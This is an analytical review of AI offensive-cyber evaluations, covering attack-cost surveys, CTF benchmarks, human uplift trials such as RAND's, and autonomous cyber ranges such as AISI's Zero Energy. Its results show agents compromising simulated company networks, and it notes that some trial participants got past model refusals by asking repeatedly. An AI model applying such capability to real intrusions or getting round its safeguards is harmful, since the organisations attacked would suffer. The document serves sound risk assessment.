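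To find the bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. For each stage, the experts estimated the direct expenses and the number of working days a typical Google security expert would need without AI. The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost.

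| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Most AI tests concentrate on exploitation, which accounts for only a tenth of the cost, although some of the work of writing an exploit probably falls under weaponization. The shares are rough because one or two experts estimated each attack, and one case, the SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020, raised the share for actions on objectives from 11% to 18%.

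The researchers then chose 50 challenges that test skills relevant to the bottlenecks. They took them from the private collection of the company Pattern Labs, so that the model could not have seen the answers in training. The model had 30 turns per challenge and could run one command per turn.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection and similar tasks, 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. It often made simple errors in its commands or got stuck trying small variations of the same idea.

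Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) concluded in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that AI models of the time, in isolation, were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. The longer paper adds that AI mainly increased attackers' speed and scale. The challenges don't support this claim, because they didn't measure speed or scale. The researchers had proposed combining their measures of skill and scale into a "cost differential score", but the results they published for Gemini are success rates. The catalogued cases, in which attackers used AI for tasks such as research and scripting, are better evidence that AI increased speed and scale.

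If someone measured the time an attack takes, the results would be especially informative about capable attackers. The experts estimated that time for a skilled professional, and saving that professional working days is a scale effect.

If AI made weaponization free, the average attack would cost 36% less, and a capable group could afford about 1.6 attacks for the price of one. Free exploitation would let it afford only 1.1. Success rates on CTF challenges cannot measure this difference, since a model could score 100% on either kind of task.

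The calculation works best for attacks that start from scratch each time. The makers of a worm prepare it once and use it on every victim, so cheaper weaponization lowers the cost of starting a campaign but hardly changes the cost of the next victim. To estimate the effect on scale, the researchers would need to separate one-time costs from those that recur with each target, which their survey of whole attacks did not do.

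### Uplift and autonomy in the Shanghai report

Liu and colleagues divide the risk into "uplift", in which AI helps a person attack, and "autonomy", in which AI carries out the attack itself. They measure uplift with CTF challenges from Cybench and autonomy with PACEbench. They argue that CTF challenges correspond to the separate technical skills an attack requires, so they can be used to measure precisely what a user gains from AI.

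But the model works alone in both tests. Neither test compares users' performance with and without it, so the CTF part measures uplift only if the other premises hold. The tests differ mainly in length and realism. PACEbench has 32 environments: 17 with a single vulnerable machine, seven with several machines, five in which the agent must use one machine to reach the next, and three behind a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests.

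The division between uplift and autonomy also mixes skill with scale. Liu and colleagues count both new attackers and greater efficiency for existing ones as uplift. They associate autonomy with fast attacks on many targets at once, but PACEbench evaluates each environment separately and does not measure how many organisations an agent could attack in a week. An agent could therefore get a perfect score and still need a person to prepare every target.

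Liu and colleagues give no scores for the CTF tests, but report that models quickly solved challenges of low to medium difficulty and consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. On PACEbench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, 0.335 out of 1. According to the text, no model got past any of the firewalls, but the results table lists one success each for three models. Claude's overall score can only be reached by counting its success, so either the text is wrong or the score is too high. The tests ended in January 2026, and newer models have since completed long attack chains in AISI's ranges.

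On a more modest reading, the CTF challenges identify technical steps a model can take over, and PACEbench measures how far the model gets without help. Both results are relevant to beginners and to capable groups, but neither test measures how much either group would gain from using the model.

### Low scores, high scores and the number of operations

When models failed at most practitioner tasks, their scores were fairly reassuring about what beginners could do with them. A person with no security skills adds little to the technical work, so a beginner with a model can do roughly what the model can do alone. If the model cannot do the work, the first premise is false and the other five don't matter.

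The result was reassuring about unskilled attackers only if the test measured the model's abilities fairly. Gemini had only 30 commands per challenge, and it might have scored higher with more commands or a better scaffold. The result was not reassuring about skilled attackers, who could use a model for the steps it did well and do the rest themselves. A model that solved a fifth of the challenges might already have saved them time.

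High scores have removed this reason for confidence, but they do not show that a beginner can use the model in an attack. A model that solves every expert task satisfies the first premise, and the other premises must also hold.

A near-perfect score is even less informative about how many operations a skilled group can run. The earlier team has 200 hours of working time, and each operation needs 40 hours, so it can attack five targets. If 10 of those 40 hours are spent on work that resembles CTF challenges, a perfect model that needs no supervision raises the team's maximum to between six and seven targets. If 36 hours are spent on such work, the maximum rises to 50. The model's score is the same in both cases, because the test measures whether the model can do the work, not how much of an operation consists of that work.

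Computing costs are easy to measure. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Because no attempts failed, these are also the costs per success. At the hypothetical wage of $50 an hour used earlier, $15.17 would pay for about 18 minutes of an operator's time. For tasks like these, computing costs are unlikely to limit a capable group.

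The group's own time might limit how many targets it can attack. Someone has to prepare each task, check the result and decide what to do with it, and AISI's CTF scores do not include this time. Once a model solves nearly every challenge, its score also has little room to rise. A later model that needed a tenth of the supervision could let a group attack far more targets but would score about the same.

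## Experiments with people: how much AI helps novices and experts

Unlike a CTF test, an uplift study includes the person who would use the model, so it can test more of what has to go right before a beginner can do expert work.

### How an uplift study works

In a cyber uplift study, the researchers first find out how skilled the participants are and sort them into tiers, such as novices and people with a technical background. Within each tier, a random draw decides who gets AI. Both groups then attempt the same challenges under the same time limit, and the researchers compare how many people succeed:

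*uplift = share who succeed with AI − share who succeed without AI*

If 40% of novices succeed with AI and 20% without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Screening participants for skill matters because averaging novices with people who gained nothing could hide a large gain among the novices. If the time limit is short, an AI that only saves time can seem to supply skill, because more of the slow but competent participants finish before the deadline.

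An uplift study tests skill substitution more directly than a test of a model working alone, because the participants have to state the goal, judge the AI's answers and recover from failures themselves. But the researchers usually supply the model and a target they know is vulnerable.

Comparing people with and without AI can go wrong in ways that are rare in drug trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that people in the group without AI can use a commercial chatbot after hours. Even if they follow the rules, their search engine may show them AI-written answers. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%, but a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it. That group's success rate rises to 25%, so the study finds an uplift of 15 points instead of 20. Participants may also share solutions, and those with little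 reason to try hard may do badly with or without AI.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that a developer may update the model partway through a trial. It also cites interviews with 16 people who have run uplift trials in cybersecurity and other fields. Their recurring problem was how quickly both the models and people's familiarity with them changed.

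### RAND's trial with 157 participants

AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial on hacking because little was known about how much AI helps attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours for the harder challenges (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026).

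The main outcome was whether participants completed three attack chains, each covering an attack from beginning to end. Differences between people with and without AI were generally not statistically significant in any skill tier. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The figures below concern the easiest chain and the speed of people who completed a challenge.

| | Novices | Technical participants |
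|---|---|---|
| Gain in completion of the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed of finishers with AI, compared with finishers without it | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |

If a result is not statistically significant, chance alone could plausibly have produced it, but AI may still have made a difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group contained 40 novices and that 38% completed the chain with AI and 20% without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 37 points, so the data would be consistent with AI having no effect or nearly tripling the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points, the researchers would need about 96 novices in each group. The comparison between AI's effect on novices and its effect on technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the uncertainty of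 two estimates.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new causal claims, which would raise the sample from 96 novices to about 163. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes the preparation of an uplift study, concludes that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for such studies and that researchers should describe how AI changes what people do. The stricter threshold suits a decision that depends on a number, such as whether a model has passed a developer's risk threshold, but it would make many uplift studies too expensive to run before the models went out of date.

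RAND's most useful finding, a descriptive one, is that novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to get started but did not help them as much with what followed. That fits the argument that an attacker who gets past one obstacle may soon meet the next.

Two features of the trial make its figures hard to apply to real attackers. Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those (about one in five AI users) had to follow up three or more times. An attacker who had removed the safeguards might have gained more. The speed figures also cover only people who finished. If AI helped some slow novices finish instead of giving up, their long times would lower the AI group's average speed and hide part of the benefit.

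### The same challenges with an agent

RAND then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved each challenge in under an hour using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, and the computing cost less than $20 in total. Sperisen and colleagues gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The only other human help was minimal supervision to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

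| | Trial with people | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Models of 2025, such as GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| What the AI did | Answered questions in a chat | Ran the commands itself |
| What the person did | Carried out the attack with the AI's advice | Stated the goal and dealt with stalled processes |
| Who the person was | A novice or technical participant | A RAND researcher |
| Result on the harder challenges | Almost no completions | All solved |

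The retest changed the model, the software around it and the person's role all at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of the model's contribution. It tested nine models working alone on two small reverse-engineering challenges with identical tools, and scored how many of seven key facts they understood about each program. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which RAND's participants had used as a chatbot, averaged 2.2 and 3.2 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 6.6 and 6.0. A newer model can therefore make a large difference even when the tools stay the same.

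How a model gets its information can matter just as much. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, averaged 3.2 points on one of the challenges when it had to fetch the code piece by piece. It averaged 6.8 when the researchers put all the code into the prompt, in a readable form reconstructed from the finished program. They found no significant overall change for the three leading commercial models. RAND's participants had to decide what to show a chatbot and then carry out its suggestions, so some of their failures may have come from this exchange rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge.

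A new trial could separate these causes by randomly assigning novices to no AI, a current model as a chatbot, or the same model inside Claude Code. The difference in results between the two AI groups would measure how much more the agent helps novices than the chatbot does.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges without expertise. This is a reasonable inference for the challenges themselves, because the instructions required no special knowledge and finding the flag confirms that the job is done. But no novice took part in the retest. The researchers knew that the challenges had solutions, and they could tell a stalled process from a slow one. A novice might stop too early, fail at installation (though a chatbot could help with that) or give the agent a misleading goal. Measuring how often this happens would require a new group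 of novices. If 60% of them succeeded on the harder chains, the uplift would be close to 60 percentage points, since almost nobody completed those chains without AI.

The reported times and costs are also harder to interpret because Sperisen and colleagues saw a model use progress that a different model had left behind on a target, which saved time and money. A real attacker could benefit in the same way from a system that someone else had already broken into, but a run with such help overstates what an agent can do from a fresh start.

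They go further and expect unskilled people to be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. The retest only partly supports this, because someone had already chosen the targets and made them vulnerable. But the first trial was reassuring mainly because nearly everyone failed the hard challenges, and the retest removes that reassurance.

### One student with an agent framework

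In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) observed only one beginner using an agent, and she was one of the study's two authors. She was a computer science student with about six years of experience in operating computer systems but none in hacking competitions. She used Cybersecurity AI, an open-source agent framework, mostly with Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7. After practising on beginner tasks, she attempted five challenges from an Austrian national competition. The study compared her with 29 survey respondents who had tried the same competition's challenges, though not all of them had tried every challenge.

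| Challenge | Respondents who solved it | Average time they reported | The student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed (beginner) | 89% of 18 | 1.8 hours | Solved in 7 hours |
| Cyber-Gateway (easy) | 100% of 7 | 0.8 hours | Solved in 1 hour |
| Nokia (easy) | 100% of 10 | 2.3 hours | Solved in 1 hour |
| KDF_Dream (medium) | 25% of 4 | 3.3 hours | Unsolved after 10 hours |
| 60-seconds-to-flag (hard) | 50% of 4 | 7.7 hours | Solved in 4 hours |

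Her four solutions would be impressive for a complete beginner, but three were to challenges that nearly every respondent who tried them had solved. Nobody with a similar background attempted the challenges without AI, so the study can't estimate uplift. The respondents volunteered for the survey and reported their times from memory, and many of them also used AI in their own work.

How she worked is more informative than her score. On CorpoFeed, the framework failed to use a debugging tool correctly, and she had to do a calculation by hand. Someone without her engineering background might have got stuck. On KDF_Dream, she and the agent tried twenty approaches without success, while the one expert who reported on that challenge solved it in an hour on the first attempt. She said the framework helped mainly by showing her where to start and breaking the problem into steps, which resembles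 the onboarding effect in RAND's trial. Schachner and Wachter started the project in late 2024 and used far weaker models than those in RAND's retest.

### Whether skilled people gain more

A large hacking competition suggests that AI matters no less to experts than to novices, at least for speed. The security training company Hack The Box held the competition, NeuroGrid, over three days in November 2025, with 36 challenges in nine fields. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams of people without agents. Every team in the comparison had attempted at least one challenge.

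| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human teams | AI teams' speed, relative to human teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

Higher-ranked AI teams had a smaller advantage over human teams in challenges solved but a larger one in speed. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best AI team. AI may have slowed the lowest-ranked teams. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

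If the pattern is causal, AI mainly helps weak teams solve more challenges and strong teams work faster. However, the data are observational and come from a vendor that sells training to the companies it advises. The teams also chose whether to use agents. Those that had already built a working agent may have been more skilled or determined than the average human team, which would raise both their solve rate and their speed.

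The "elite" label is also a problem because it is based on a team's rank in the same competition. A mediocre team that AI made very fast could enter the top 5%, and its speed would then count as evidence that AI helps elite teams. Hack The Box would have needed to measure skill beforehand to find out whether skilled people gain more. If the company took the top 5% of each group separately, the 4.1 figure is also based on only six AI teams.

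No randomised trial of experts carrying out whole intrusions with and without AI appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), tested reverse engineering and found that AI helped novices more than experts. It recruited 24 self-described experts, with an average of six years of experience, and 24 novices, with an average of two. Each person worked on two challenges and had AI help on one, chosen at random. They could use models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet through a chat window and buttons that summarised or renamed pieces of code.

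The researchers scored each participant's written explanation of the program and divided the score by the minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a rise of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded figures. With AI, their rate did not differ significantly from the experts' rate. Experts improved only marginally with AI, the improvement was not significant, and the AI's false claims about vulnerabilities misled some of them.

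With 24 experts, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain. Doria and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, acknowledge in their later work that a test for a difference cannot show that two groups are the same. The study also used old models. In the later work, three newer models (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3) worked alone on the same two challenges. They scored within one point of the ten best human performers on each and took 11 minutes on average, compared with 75 and 47 minutes for those people on the two challenges. An expert has much more to gain from an assistant that can do the whole analysis than from one that suggests names for functions.

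### What an experiment needs to record

The Basque study's main measure, points per minute, combines skill and speed. A novice who scores 3 points in 75 minutes has a rate of 0.04. The rate doubles if the novice scores 6 points in the same time, which would be skill substitution, or 3 points in half the time. An expert who would solve the challenge anyway can raise the rate only by working faster. That matters for scale, because an operator who spends fewer hours on each target can attack more targets.

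We can therefore learn about both beginners and capable teams from one experiment if it includes people at both skill levels and records success and working time separately. The results in this example are invented.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Working hours per attempt without AI | Working hours per attempt with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 40% | 8 | 8 |
| Experts | 90% | 92% | 8 | 2 |

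With AI, the experts go from about 22 successes in 200 working hours to about 92, and the novices go from about 1 to about 10. A study that recorded only success would report an uplift of 2 points for experts and 35 for novices, and readers might wrongly conclude that experts have no use for AI.

The working hours have to be hours of human attention, not the time a task takes from start to finish. RAND's figure of 1.4 and NeuroGrid's figure of 4.1 both describe how quickly people or teams finished, so neither measures how much attention AI saved.

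Checking the agent's work also takes time. Doria and colleagues gave the model's answer a score of zero in 17 runs. In about 70% of these, the model had hardly looked at the program and made up a full explanation. All of those runs came from open-weight models. An expert could probably spot such an answer quickly and lose only a few minutes, but a novice might act on it, and the whole attack could fail.

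The time AI saves experts may be the more important effect for the most serious attackers. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that AI agents will expand what cyber operations can achieve mainly by easing the shortage of human experts. The existing experiments don't quite measure this. RAND timed people on complete attack chains but focused on those below expert level, and Basque and colleagues timed experts on only one part of the work.

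## Cyber ranges: whether AI can complete one intrusion alone

The experiments with people did not establish how much expert time AI saves over a whole intrusion. Testers approach that question with a cyber range, a simulated network in which they give an AI agent a goal and record how far it gets without human help. If the agent reaches the goal, that part of the operation requires almost no expert time.

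### How a run works

In The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, the agent's goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a simulated company. In the set-up described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent works from a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. Its scaffold is an ordinary loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times AISI's standard budget for a CTF challenge. A model can't take in nearly that much text at once, so the scaffold condenses the older part of the record during the run.

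Many runs stop short of the goal. AISI therefore gives partial credit for each step and groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. The steps are very unequal amounts of work, though. According to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the best run by any model up to February 2026 completed 22 of the 32 steps. Those 22 steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated for the whole range. The agent had done 69% of the steps and 43% of the work. On these figures, the steps it completed take a person about 16 minutes each, and the ten it missed take about 48. (AISI later put the whole range at 20 hours, so the human times are rough.)

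Testers run each exercise several times because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. An agent that succeeds in 30% of runs has an 83% chance of at least one success in five. A real attacker may not get five equal chances, because every run in a range starts afresh, whereas a failed attempt on a company may leave traces that lead it to fix the weakness.

The last choice is whether anyone defends the network. Nobody defends AISI's first two ranges, and the agent loses no points for actions that would set off an alarm.

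### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The table shows how far models got in The Last Ones up to April 2026.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

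Better models and bigger token budgets both helped. Across the seven models in its paper, AISI found that each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps, with no sign of levelling off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%. Raising the budget takes money but no technical skill, so unskilled attackers can do it too. But for Opus 4.6 the tenfold increase added only about six steps. At that rate it would have needed several hundred times the larger budget to finish, even if the last steps were no harder than the earlier ones. Mythos Preview finished three times within the existing budget.

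Mythos Preview's runs varied widely around their average of 22 steps. Three completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model), which reached the goal in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached it in 3 of 10. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance. If two models each had a true success rate of 45%, about one in four such comparisons would show a gap of at least three successes. The difference between three successes and none for any earlier model is more informative, because the earlier models rarely came near the end.

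Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. It has seven steps, fewer than the first range, but it was harder for models. The most recent models in the paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none completed more than three. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to complete the range. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, since it got stuck in the sections with ordinary computers and networks. The newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 runs.

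AISI concluded from the first success on The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The range's builders had planted flaws for an attacker to find, so a model that completed it had shown that it could follow a route that was certain to exist.

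### Zero Energy

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the institute's next range, Zero Energy, as a test of whether a model can find and exploit an attack path in a security-reviewed company network where nobody has deliberately planted one. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. According to a newsletter cited in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC's reviewers found no complete route to the goal.

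The network had separate zones for general business, systems management and research. Its protections included a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that watches individual machines for malicious activity. The agent started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research zone and prove it by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave it no other guidance.

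AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost of a success | $168 | $429 | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an infrastructure problem unrelated to the test, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026). Help Net Security reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. That model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 at OpenAI's public prices for software developers.

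The results surprised AISI. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Both successful models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. OpenAI had already placed both models at "critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its framework.

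After twelve successes in twelve runs, 74% is a reasonable lower limit for the model's true success rate on this network under these conditions. A model with that rate would have about a one in 40 chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. The result is still very different from that on The Last Ones, an easier network where the best model had failed four times in ten.

GPT-5.6 Sol's result is harder to interpret because AISI says the model might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up. Its failures are therefore weak evidence that an attacker could not use it against such a network. They are better evidence of how quickly the models improved, since OpenAI released all three between July and November 2026.

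### Conditions that made Zero Energy easier or harder

A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They were supposed to break into machines on the outer edge of the network first, but they could reach protected internal servers directly. They still had no passwords. The test effectively became one of assumed compromise. In Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI says that the next version will have stronger isolation and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

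There was also no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alert or disconnect a machine, although protective software ran automatically on individual machines. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

Other conditions made the range harder than many real targets. It had no forgotten old systems and no employees to deceive, and specialists had reviewed its security. Its small size could have made it easier or harder, since the models had less to search but also fewer places where someone might have left a mistake. The network was also entirely on the company's own premises, which AISI calls unusual today. Most organisations depend on cloud services for logins and security, but Zero Energy included none.

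AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards and did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It regards its findings as a minimum because the agent could do better with a person steering it, a better scaffold or a bigger budget.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. That judgement depends on how poorly many companies protect themselves, which the NCSC knows from its own work. A model that needs 15 hours for a network without a planted route could well need less for one that nobody has reviewed, provided it can get in.

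### Many machines and few useful ones

In Zero Energy, AISI recorded whether the model reached one narrow goal. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a network an agent could take over. The researchers, at Fudan University, built eight ranges with 156 internal machines and made them public. Only 43 of the machines are on an attack route. The other 113 waste the attacker's time, as most machines in a real network would.

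The agent starts with the address of an entry point and has to break into the first machine itself. It gets at most 500 steps and two hours. Afterwards, the researchers' software checks each machine for evidence that the agent took control of it, and distinguishes an ordinary user's access from full control. GPT-5.5, working in OpenAI's programming agent Codex, scored highest of the six systems tested. It solved 31.7% of the tasks on average, and 43.9% at least once in three runs. Claude Opus 4.7 came second at 15.0%, excluding 12 runs that stopped because the model refused to continue.

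GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, so its modest score here doesn't mean it can't finish a long attack. A two-hour limit would have turned all 23 successes on Zero Energy into failures, since the fastest took more than five hours. A short limit makes sense when outside researchers need to be able to afford the test, but a real attacker can usually let an agent run overnight.

Many failures came from poor judgement about where to look. Agents spent much of their budget on machines with no weakness. In one range, they broke into the company's internal wiki but did not search it thoroughly for information that would have led them to the next system. An experienced attacker would normally make that search. The same agent's results could also vary widely between runs.

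Liu, Dai and colleagues then gave the agents hints. A map of the network helped little, but when the agents also received details of specific weaknesses, the best score rose to 46.3%. The increase gives a rough idea of what a knowledgeable partner would add. A skilled operator working with GPT-5.5 might spend a few minutes pointing the agent at the right machine and save hours of searching. A beginner could not give such hints unless they had worked at the company and knew its systems.

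A second set of tasks covered websites and other web applications, which are a common way into a network. It contained 110 weaknesses in 15 real applications. On average, GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1% of the weaknesses, and over three attempts it found at least one in 12 of the 15 applications. The second figure is more worrying for a company, because an attacker may need only one way in. This does not mean GPT-5.5 could have entered 12 company networks, since many weaknesses expose some data without giving the attacker a foothold.

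### Skill that the scaffold supplies

A range score measures the model and the scaffold together, so a good result can come from knowledge that experts built into the scaffold. An example is Incalmo, which Singer, Lucas and colleagues introduced in 2025 for attacks on networks of many machines. The model names a general task, such as searching part of the network, and ordinary software works out the detailed commands and runs them. Models of that time could plan an attack but made too many mistakes in carrying it out, so they failed when they had to write all the commands themselves. With Incalmo, they could often complete the attack.

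A specialised scaffold does not help if the model lacks something the scaffold doesn't provide. Liu, Dai and colleagues tested PentestGPT-V2, an agent made for penetration testing (authorised attacks that check a system's security), on the cases that every agent had failed. It failed too, although it could examine the network and test for weaknesses, because it missed the same information as the other agents inside the systems it had entered.

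Whether this matters to an attacker depends on who can get the scaffold. If its makers publish it, a beginner gets the experts' knowledge along with the model. If criminal groups have to build their own, only those with good programmers benefit at first. Zero Energy suggests that the distinction may become less important, because the newest models made or repaired tools during the run, so the scaffold has to provide less.

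### Scenarios modelled on real incidents

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities for their developers, has built scenarios that include more of the human side of an attack. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the company's staff analyse real incidents, identify the attackers' decisions and the constraints they faced, and build new networks around them. The networks contain monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. Some include simulated employees, who may fall for a deception, or recorded meetings in which someone mentions a password. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models cannot learn them in training.

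Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The average success rate would matter to an attacker with one chance at a particular company, while the number of scenarios solved at least once would matter more to an attacker who could try repeatedly or choose among many similar companies.

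Irregular says CyScenarioBench focuses on help for low-skilled attackers, who depend on a model to plan and coordinate an operation. In Irregular's classification, which is close to the distinction between skill and scale, AI transforms what a non-expert can do, speeds up a junior practitioner, raises an expert's throughput and gives a state's hacking team "strategic scale". But GPT-6 Astra's scores measure only how often the model itself succeeds. They don't separate these four effects, because a model that can run the whole scenario could help any of the four attackers.

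Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents a way to rate a scenario's difficulty before any model attempts it. Evaluators break the scenario into steps and score each one from 0 to 10 on five abilities: finding unknown flaws, turning them into working exploits, gathering information, staying hidden, and deceiving people. A sixth score, for planning and coordination, covers the whole operation. The scores are based on the human skill required, so a newcomer to security research could manage a task scored below 4, while a task scored above 9 requires top-level skill.

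If *c₁* to *c₅* are the scores for the five abilities, the score for a step is

*step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)*

A step's score depends mostly on the hardest ability it requires. For example, a step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for staying hidden gets a combined score of 3.2. A similar formula combines the step scores into a scenario score, and the evaluators then add one fifth of the planning score.

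Irregular applied the method to a reconstruction of attacks by APT29, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The hardest of the ten steps scored 3.4, so a newcomer could complete any one of them. The whole scenario scored 5.4, which requires an experienced researcher. An agent could therefore do well on every step in isolation and still fail the operation.

The formula also shows that SOLVE+ largely leaves out how long an operation takes. Ignoring planning, ten steps that each score 3.0 come to about 5.3 together, and thirty such steps come to about 6.4. That is only 1.1 points more, although the thirty steps could take an operator three times as long. The score measures the skill an operation demands, so a capable team that wants to know how many hours an agent would save needs a separate estimate.

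### When the network has defences

A model can become much better at attacking without becoming better at staying hidden. Irregular also ran short tests in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 94% and 85% respectively. On evading defences, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

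AISI tested the same two models on Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all its completed runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The difference between them might therefore be smaller on a network with an alert security team. An agent that evades each of three independent checks 52% of the time would get past all three only 14% of the time, so a middling ability to hide could hold back an agent that is excellent at everything else. The 14% is only an illustration, because real checks are not independent and Irregular's test did not simulate three checks.

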